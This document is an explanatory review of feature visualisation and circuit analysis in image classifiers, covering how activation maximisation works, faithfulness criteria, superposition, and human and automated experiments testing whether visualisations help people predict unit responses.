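# The limits of feature visualisation and circuit analysis in explaining image classifiers

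## How the methods work and what counts as a faithful explanation

Feature visualisation and circuit analysis are two ways to explain what happens inside a neural network that classifies images. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic picture that strongly activates one part of the network, in the hope of showing what that part detects. Circuit analysis traces how several parts work together to produce a behaviour, such as recognising a dog. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks' internal workings as well as their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's foundations to early studies using these two methods.

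Researchers want such explanations because nobody writes the rules that a classifier follows. Engineers design the training procedure, which produces the rules as millions of numbers. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the pictures and diagrams that these methods produce. They question whether these describe how the network handles ordinary photographs, how much they leave out, and whether an account built from parts can capture the perception of wholes, on which human vision relies.

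### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The list most often comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The network computes its scores in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to them, often one that turns every negative number into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label tends to get the highest score.

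Most layers in a convolutional network consist of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. A unit is one channel, or one neuron in a layer without such maps. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this number is a summary of the map, such as its average.

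In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman visualised a network with five convolutional layers, followed by two layers of 4,096 neurons and a final layer of 1,000, one for each class. The first convolutional layer had 64 filters and the other four had 256 each. They trained the network on 1.2 million photographs, and its top label was wrong for 39.7% of the images they held back for checking. According to Barez and colleagues, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found in 2014 that early layers of a similar network detected edges and that deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

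A vision transformer instead cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much each patch should be influenced by each of the others and mixes their numbers accordingly. A small neural network then transforms each patch's numbers separately. Any two patches can therefore exchange information in the first layer, whereas early convolutional filters cover only a few pixels, so a convolutional network combines information from opposite corners of an image only after several layers. In principle, this makes it easier for a transformer to relate distant parts of an object, though it takes experiments to find out whether a trained one does so.

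### Activation maximisation

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to search a dataset for the real images that excite it most, called its natural exemplars. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out two problems with these exemplars. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, we can't tell from the photograph whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative images. Activation maximisation avoids both problems by building an image from scratch.

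The procedure starts from random noise. The researcher feeds the noise through the trained network and reads off the activation of the chosen unit. Backpropagation, the same calculation that adjusts the weights during training, then yields the gradient: for every pixel and colour, how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. A program moves all the pixel values a small step in the direction that increases the activation, feeds in the altered image, and repeats. The weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. If x_t is the image after t steps, a(x) the unit's activation and ε the size of a step, the update is

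x_(t+1) = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

The optimisation loop stops when the activation passes some threshold or after a set number of steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The activation usually has many peaks as the image varies, so the optimisation finds one near the starting image, which may not be the highest.

In this bare form the method gives pictures that nobody can read. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly excites the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, and that the classifier duly labels a bell pepper, but that looks to a person like coloured static. Such patterns are close relatives of adversarial examples, images with slight alterations that make a network give an entirely different label. Researchers therefore maximise the activation minus a weighted penalty:

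x* = arg max over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) grows as the image departs from what the researcher regards as picture-like, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness and colour. Another common choice adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. The static returns if λ is zero, but if λ is very large, the penalty outweighs the unit's activation and produces a smooth or blank image that would look much the same for any unit.

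The penalty comes from the researcher and has no counterpart in the network. A finished visualisation therefore reflects both the unit's sensitivities and somebody's choice of what a readable picture is like. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems, adds that researchers also adjust the method itself, keeping the changes that make its pictures more intelligible. It would then be circular to cite that intelligibility as evidence that networks learn intelligible features. The essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

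Other evidence can help confirm an interpretation of a feature visualisation. In an example from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, a visualisation of one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimised for several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better guess. Natural images that strongly activated the unit broadly supported this guess, and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

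The researcher must also choose what to maximise: one neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer, or the score of a class. For classes, Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score to the final probability, because an image can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. The image then doesn't show what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

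Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced and named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used a hard constraint instead of a penalty, rescaling the image after every step to keep its overall magnitude fixed. Their networks had learned without labels from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12, and were not classifiers of photographs. They ran the procedure from nine random starting points for each unit, and to their surprise most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This suggested that each unit responded mainly to one pattern, which a single image could show. But when they moved to patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer converged, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier data were so simple. The standard classifier in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues takes much larger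 images, of 227 by 227 pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the technique to ImageNet classifiers, which they believed no one had done before. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get clearer images, and later papers added further constraints for the same purpose. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier also known as InceptionV1, many of them striking and easy to name. They were enthusiastic about the method, but wrote that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

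### From units to circuits

A picture of what excites a unit does not show how the network computes that response or how it then uses it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed answering both questions by studying the connections between units, and set out three claims that this approach would depend on.

- **Features.** The fundamental units of a neural network are features, which correspond to directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of the units in a layer, and the simplest case is a single unit on its own.
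- **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these as rigorously as the features themselves. A circuit in this sense is a subgraph of the network: a set of features with the weighted connections between them.
- **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later unit takes input from both, so it responds to heads facing either way. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. They also acknowledge more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so the pathways are only part of the mechanism.

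"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative, and the evidence for them is uneven. Its best case for meaningful features is a family of curve detectors, which it examines in seven different ways. Its evidence for universality, which it describes as anecdotal, is that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, appear in four different convolutional architectures.

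Later researchers mostly find circuits by intervening on the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The researcher picks a task and a dataset for it, treats the network as a graph of components, identifies the components the task depends on, and then proposes and tests a description of what each one does. A central tool is activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. For example, while a classifier processes a photograph of a dog, a researcher might overwrite one component's activations with the values it had for a photograph of a car. If the score for "dog" drops sharply, that component carried information the answer depended on. The test detects only information that differs between the two inputs, so it would miss a component that registers "outdoor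 scene" if both photographs were taken outdoors.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things, and this makes a network harder to explain. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues observe that if two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over an overlapping set of units. In InceptionV1 they found a unit that responded to windows above wheels and detected cars and little else. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over several units that mainly detected dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, and the network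 needs fewer units. Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the mixing. These small networks learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The features often look more coherent than the layer's units, but the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on the language model GPT-4, in which researchers replaced real activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's performance fell to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

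### Two senses of faithfulness

An explanation can be clear, detailed and wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two studies that gave seemingly valid but incompatible accounts of how networks trained on the same algorithmic task worked. Researchers could not choose between them on plausibility alone, which is why they also ask whether an explanation is faithful to the network. "Faithful" means something different for feature visualisations than for circuits.

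A feature visualisation is faithful if it reflects how the network processes real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turn this into a testable requirement. Photographs of cats share paws, whiskers and fur, so they should excite many of the same units throughout the network, and a good visualisation of the "cat" output should excite those units too. If it produces a high score mainly through other units, it shows a way of exciting the output that plays little part when the network processes photographs of cats. Even two photographs of cats do not excite identical units, so Geirhos and colleagues take the similarity between photographs of the same class as the most that a visualisation could achieve. They also formally define a visualisation method as unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently. Their verbal description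 gives the converse, in which the picture changes but the unit's behaviour on relevant images does not. In either case, a person could not reliably infer the unit's behaviour from the picture.

A circuit is faithful if the behaviour remains when the rest of the network is disabled. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the usual measure, the gap in performance between the full model and the circuit alone, with a smaller gap meaning a more faithful circuit. Because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself, researchers also ask for minimality, meaning that every part of the circuit is needed, and completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) stresses that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. For example, a circuit can omit components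 that work against the behaviour without reducing performance, but it then misdescribes the mechanism. Many different circuits may also reach the same level of faithfulness.

Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on how the rest of the network is disabled, which can mean setting its activations to zero or replacing them with averages or with values from another input. They add that a circuit may match the full model well on average over a dataset but poorly on a particular input. A single faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the intervention and the dataset.

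These two kinds of faithfulness are independent. A set of components might reproduce a classifier's score for "dog" almost perfectly even though nobody can say what any of them responds to. A visualisation might accurately show what activates one unit without showing whether that unit affects the classifier's output. Neither kind shows whether a person who studies the explanation can then predict what the network will do. That also depends on the person, so it has to be tested in experiments with people.

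### What the methods leave out by design

An explanation can be faithful to the network but cover only a small part of what it does because of the method used. In feature visualisation, researchers normally visualise one unit at a time. If superposition is common, a feature spread across twenty units will not show up clearly in a picture of any one of them. Researchers can instead maximise the activation of a mixture of units, but they have to know which mixture to try, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

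The method also covers only the extreme of a unit's response. Optimisation generally yields one image that excites the unit very strongly, often far more strongly than any photograph does. Units mostly operate at lower levels of activation, and the image may reveal little about what excites them there. It may also show only one of several kinds of stimulus that excite the unit. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face-detecting unit that responded to both human and lion faces, and they note that optimisation from different starting points often converges on similar images, so repeated runs do not reliably reveal the variety. Natural exemplars are more informative here, because a researcher can look through images that excite the unit weakly or moderately as well as those that excite it most.

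Circuit analysis looks beyond single units, but it studies one chosen behaviour at a time. Researchers define the task, and they have tended to pick tasks that are simple to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there, and they warn that it makes analysing an arbitrary behaviour look easier than it is. Olah and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a whole model. They accepted this for the sake of rigour, since a claim about a small circuit can be used to predict exactly what editing the weights will do. They thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about whole models into claims about circuits. This was a hope about future work, and it assumes that the model's behaviour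 can be divided up in that way.

### Parts and wholes

Human vision is a hard test of that assumption because much of it relies on configural processing, which is recognition that depends on how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. Faces are an everyday example. If you cut up a photograph of a friend's face and shuffle the eyes, nose and mouth, every part is still there, but the friend is very hard to recognise.

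Gestalt grouping is the tendency to see separate elements as one figure. For example, the broken white line along the middle of a road looks like a single line, although it is made of separate strokes of paint. The principles psychologists use to describe such effects include proximity (near things group together), similarity (like things group together), continuity (the eye follows smooth paths) and closure (a figure with gaps looks complete). Grouping differs from configural processing, which is the recognition of an object from the arrangement of its parts.

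Early in the development of feature visualisation, Nguyen and colleagues observed that many images synthesised for the "bell pepper" output show patches of shiny green skin scattered about the frame and no single pepper. They asked whether the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only the local details that distinguish peppers. We cannot tell from these images, because the method itself might produce the scattered patches. An optimiser that alters pixels one by one can raise the activation more easily by adding another patch of green skin than by arranging the patches into a whole pepper.

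## Can people predict a unit's response from its visualisation?

If a feature visualisation shows what a unit detects, someone who has studied the visualisation should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Since 2020, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, and their collaborators have tested this in a series of experiments using methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on what they see. Visualisations helped people predict the responses, but ordinary photographs helped at least as much.

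### Choosing between two photographs

In the first of these experiments, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw two ImageNet photographs and had to pick the one that very strongly activated a particular channel of InceptionV1. The other activated it very weakly. In two conditions, participants also saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it as little as possible, displayed beside the photographs. These were feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in one condition and natural exemplars in the other. A third condition had no reference images. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

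The ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualisations and 92% with natural exemplars, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without any references they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars than with visualisations, and more often reported being very confident.

Borowski and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 23 participants, to test whether training helps people read feature visualisations. Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than lay people, and both groups did better with exemplars. The researchers also used the first experiment to check whether published visualisations give a flattering impression, since authors tend to print the ones that look meaningful. Participants did only slightly better on units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled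 out as interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. With so few participants, neither comparison rules out a modest effect.

The number of reference images mattered more. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 64% for visualisations and 73% for exemplars. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment, it was 72% and 91%. Accuracy with exemplars had barely changed since the first experiment, but accuracy with visualisations had fallen ten points from 82%. The 82% is therefore a rather unstable estimate, though accuracy was higher with exemplars in both experiments. Many papers print just one visualisation per unit, so the 64% is probably more relevant to their readers.

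Exemplars arguably had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles photographs, so the test should use photographs. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why the exemplars helped. If the references mostly show dogs and only one of the two test images does, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or grass. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. They also made the task as easy as they could by using test images from the two extremes of the unit's response, so the participants' scores are closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

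### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualisation could say that this experiment did not test the method's main strength, which is separating things that usually appear together in photographs, such as a bird and its branch. If a synthetic image contains only what causes a unit's response, people who have seen it should be better at predicting how removing part of a photograph changes that response.

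In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this prediction, again on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a 90 by 90 pixel square, trying every possible position. They kept the copy in which the square reduced the activation most and the copy in which the activation stayed highest. Participants saw both copies and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Each participant completed 18 trials, covering units from nine layers, and saw only one type of reference image. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition, and the paper's two first authors also did the task as experts.

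| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Exemplars blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Accuracy with visualisations was 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its main text. This was seven or eight points higher than with no references, but visualisations had no significant advantage over any of the alternatives. The experts did best with natural exemplars.

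People reached 60% without references because they could often guess which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that someone who always chose the copy in which the square hid less of the main object would be right 63% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered the plainer patch, such as blue sky, would do equally well. Visualisations therefore added only about four points to what either rule would achieve. Participants who saw visualisations also agreed little with one another about individual trials. Their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.33 among participants who saw exemplars.

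Some of this may be due to the task. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what excites a unit, or cover several things at once, and participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Nobody knows what score a person who fully understood the unit would get. A hard task also makes small differences between conditions difficult to detect. Still, the task was equally hard for every type of reference image, and visualisations were supposed to help more than photographs with this kind of question. The experiment provides no evidence that they do. It tested only one visualisation method, but *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later use of the same task to evaluate a newer one.

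### Larger and newer models

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so it might not have to pack several features into each one. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features people recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by running the two-photograph task on nine models. The smallest was InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and others on 400 million captioned images.

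The researchers picked units at random from each model and had about 30 people judge each one. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed attention checks. With natural exemplars, people scored around 80% on every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Visualisations were less helpful than exemplars on every model tested with both. They helped more on a network trained to resist adversarial examples than on its ordinary version, but exemplars were far more helpful there too.

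Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. Their result rules out a large benefit from scale, but they could have missed a small one. The comparison of visualisations across models is also less reliable than the comparison of exemplars. Earlier researchers had tuned the visualisation method on GoogLeNet, and the same settings worked poorly on other models. The team wrote a procedure to choose the most important settings separately for each unit, but could not revisit every choice. They left vision transformers out of the visualisation comparison because the only available method needed so much noise to produce intelligible pictures that it was in effect searching at random.

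In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out a more serious problem with comparing models, which is that participants can solve the task by elimination. If the weakly activating references and one of the test photographs all show corn, participants can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much this helps, they repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. If elimination didn't help, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer.

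Subtracting the baseline changes which of the two models looks more interpretable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer was 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. The similar scores of all nine models therefore hide differences in how easy each was to guess. We don't know the corrected ranking of all nine, because Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two. Elimination also inflates the absolute scores, so some of the gap between 50% and ResNet-50's 83% doesn't come from understanding what excites the unit.

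### Less extreme photographs

All the results so far concern the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. In the standard version of the 2023 task, a unit's strongly activating reference and test images came from its top 200 or so photographs, out of roughly 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set. Success on these shows little about how well a person can predict the unit's response to the rest.

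Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made the task harder for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the 400 million captioned images. They kept the same reference images but chose test images with less extreme activations, beginning at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, though nearly 13,000 others in the training set activate it more. Accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance, and accuracy with natural exemplars also dropped sharply. The researchers then tested natural exemplars, but not visualisations, at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further. Units that people had found easy in the standard task did not reliably remain easy in the harder one.

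This test would be unfair if a unit responded to one kind of thing at the top of its range and to another lower down, because the references would then show the wrong kind. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of very high values. That is only weak evidence against the problem, since a unit that responds most to cat faces and somewhat less to car fronts could also produce a smooth distribution if the two ranges overlap. But even then, the references would mislead a person who wants to know what the unit does. I would give this result more weight than the 82% from the original experiment, because images from the top 200 are a very small share of those a classifier processes.

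### Replacing the human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could build an automatic substitute. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed an early numerical measure of this kind and recommended checking such measures against the published human responses. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which is calculated by having a program do the two-photograph task.

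The program relies on DreamSim, an existing measure of how alike two images look, which its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. It compares each test photograph with all the strongly activating references and averages the similarities, then does the same with the weakly activating references. Write q⁺ and q⁻ for the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ for the two sets of references, and s(q, E) for the average similarity of a photograph to a set. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

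p = σ( α · [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating set and 0.3 to the other set, a difference of 0.3, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45, a difference of −0.1. The expression in square brackets is then 0.4, which is positive, so the program gives the right answer a probability above one half. The constant α determines how strongly the probability depends on this expression, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

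The score matches human performance closely. Its correlation with people's average accuracy was 0.98 across the models and conditions in the 2023 data, and 0.80 for individual units. The researchers estimated that no measure could do much better than 0.82 for individual units, because about 30 responses per unit give only a rough figure for human accuracy. They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before, showing 236 new participants the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between.

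Zimmermann and colleagues could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human judges. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units scored about equally well in most models, and the averages differed mainly because some models had many more units that were close to uninterpretable. Within models, scores tended to be higher in deeper layers and in wider ones. The result for width is consistent with wider layers needing less superposition, although wider layers may also differ in other ways.

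They also followed one ResNet-50 through its training. Its average score rose to around 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. The score was already well above chance before training, when the weights were random. The untrained network's units responded largely to colour, so each unit's top photographs looked alike.

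A unit can therefore score highly without having learned anything useful, as long as the photographs at the top of its range look similar to one another and different from those at the bottom. The program also gets any advantage that people get from elimination, since it too compares the test images with the weakly activating references. The main analysis uses natural exemplars, so it compares how coherent units are and does not test feature visualisation, though the same calculation can be run on synthetic references. Other researchers have nonetheless adopted the score as a general measure of interpretability. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how interpretable neurons are in four ImageNet-trained networks, two of them vision transformers.

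### Single units or directions

The four Tübingen studies mostly test single units, and participants' low scores could mean that superposition makes single units the wrong things to test. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged that they had assumed features correspond to units, but noted that the assumption could not be entirely wrong because people did better than chance.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested the alternative with 481 participants. They first tested 80 units of ResNet-50 and largely reproduced the 2023 result for that model, with 78.8% correct compared with 83.0% in the original. For each unit, they then found a related direction in the same layer. They took the 300 photographs that most activated the unit, broke down the layer's activations on them into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often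 strongest. With photographs chosen for these directions, participants scored 83.5%.

In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to stop participants from answering by category alone, for example by noticing that one set of references showed monkeys and the other did not. They picked weakly activating references from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. Participants scored 85.1% for directions and 76.2% for single units, a wider gap than in the first experiment. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the control had only partly worked.

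The choice between units and directions also affected which network was judged more interpretable. The two networks were about equal when judged by single units, but ResNet-50 was more interpretable when judged by directions. The automated score had put VGG16 slightly ahead. The researchers think ResNet-50 makes more use of superposition, so tests on its units underestimate its interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that in AlexNet, another early ImageNet classifier, a different set of directions were a better basis for explanation than single neurons.

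However, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic improvement over the original units when they applied their automated score to features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Their analysis, which they describe as a first exploration, used a different way of finding directions and an artificial judge, so it does not directly contradict the human results. It does suggest that not every decomposition helps. Even where directions help, the improvement is between four and nine points. Colin and colleagues used only photographs as references, so their experiments did not test whether a feature visualisation of a direction would be more useful than one of a unit.

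### Predicting without understanding

A person can choose the right photograph for a poor reason, and a test that makes this harder better shows what the explanation conveys. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built such a test for sparse autoencoder features in two recent vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They paired test images that the model represented as very similar but that activated the chosen feature to very different degrees. In a collection of bird photographs, for instance, noticing that one image contains a bird is then not enough to choose correctly. The scores indicate how much information the explanations carried, but they do not measure what people would learn, because the judge was a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra.

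For DINOv3 on one set of bird photographs, the judge scored 59.0% with a written description of the feature and 64.3% with strongly activating images. Adding weakly activating images raised this to 70.3%. Gu and colleagues then added a different kind of synthetic picture, made by turning the feature up or down inside the model and converting the altered activations back into an image. These pictures show what changes in a particular photograph, and adding them raised the score to 71.4%. On ImageNet, where objects differ more obviously, the judge did better with every type of explanation, but adding the altered pictures to the full set of examples lowered its score slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. Seeing when a feature is absent helped more than either kind of extra detail about when it is present.

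The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) involved more than choosing between two images. Its 21 participants had to work out what a feature stood for and then estimate how strongly it would respond to different parts of new images. The researchers limited the study to two features because even these took people 25 minutes on average.

In the paper that identified the problem of elimination, Colin and colleagues proposed two quicker tasks that have no wrong option to rule out. In one, participants click on the part of a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence. The team used these tasks to compare sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw a synthetic visualisation together with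 nine natural exemplars and maps of where the feature responded in each, so the results can't show how much the visualisation contributed.

On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the features of a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. The features of four more general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Across the six models, interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet. This agrees with the 2023 finding that better models are not easier to interpret, which came from a different task and tested units instead of features. However, six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. People could more easily locate and describe features that responded to a small, definite region of the image than features that responded to large areas.

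Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which researchers have often treated as a good source of interpretable features. Yet of the six models, DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task, and participants' descriptions of its features agreed least with one another.

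## What a maximally activating image can reveal about a unit

When people predict a unit's responses badly from its visualisation, they may be misreading the picture, or the picture may be a poor guide to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues studied the pictures without asking anyone to interpret them. They measured whether InceptionV1 processes visualisations in the same way as photographs, and worked out mathematically how much anyone could infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

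### Comparing paths through the network

The path test checks whether a class visualisation excites many of the same units as photographs of its class. It uses units in the last layer because researchers know what those units were trained to respond to, such as photographs of cats for the "cat" output, whereas nobody knows for certain what a unit in the middle of the network detects.

Geirhos and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They fed InceptionV1 these visualisations and a set of photographs that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations in its 138 layers and sublayers. For each pair of images, they measured how similar a layer's activations were using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations for each image by size and compares the two rankings. The correlation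 is 1 if the rankings match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. They sampled both the classes and the pairs because a full comparison across all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

These correlations are hard to interpret on their own, since even photographs of a cat and an aeroplane may both contain blue sky. The researchers therefore rescaled the results for each layer. Write s_same for the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_vis for a visualisation and a photograph of its own class. The score is

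score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other things do. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for s_same, 0.3 for s_diff and 0.35 for s_vis, the score is 0.25.

In roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the score stayed close to 0, meaning that photographs of a class resembled that class's visualisations about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. The score rose in the last third. Some rise is expected, because the optimiser has to raise the "cat" output through the units that feed directly into it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still arise through different processing paths in the network.

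The low scores continue into layers that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described as responding to parts of objects, which a good picture should show correctly whatever its colours. A mismatch in only the earliest layers would not matter much, because a picture can have unnatural edges and colours and still show the right object.

The network might also process any unfamiliar image in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore doesn't explain the result. Visualisations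 may differ from ImageNet photographs much more than NINCO's photographs do, but that would be a reason to doubt that they show how the network processes photographs.

Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural ones, which is one sign of how much the two kinds of image differ. When they stopped the optimisation early, at the activation level of a natural image, the resulting pictures looked no more like photographs. They also had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

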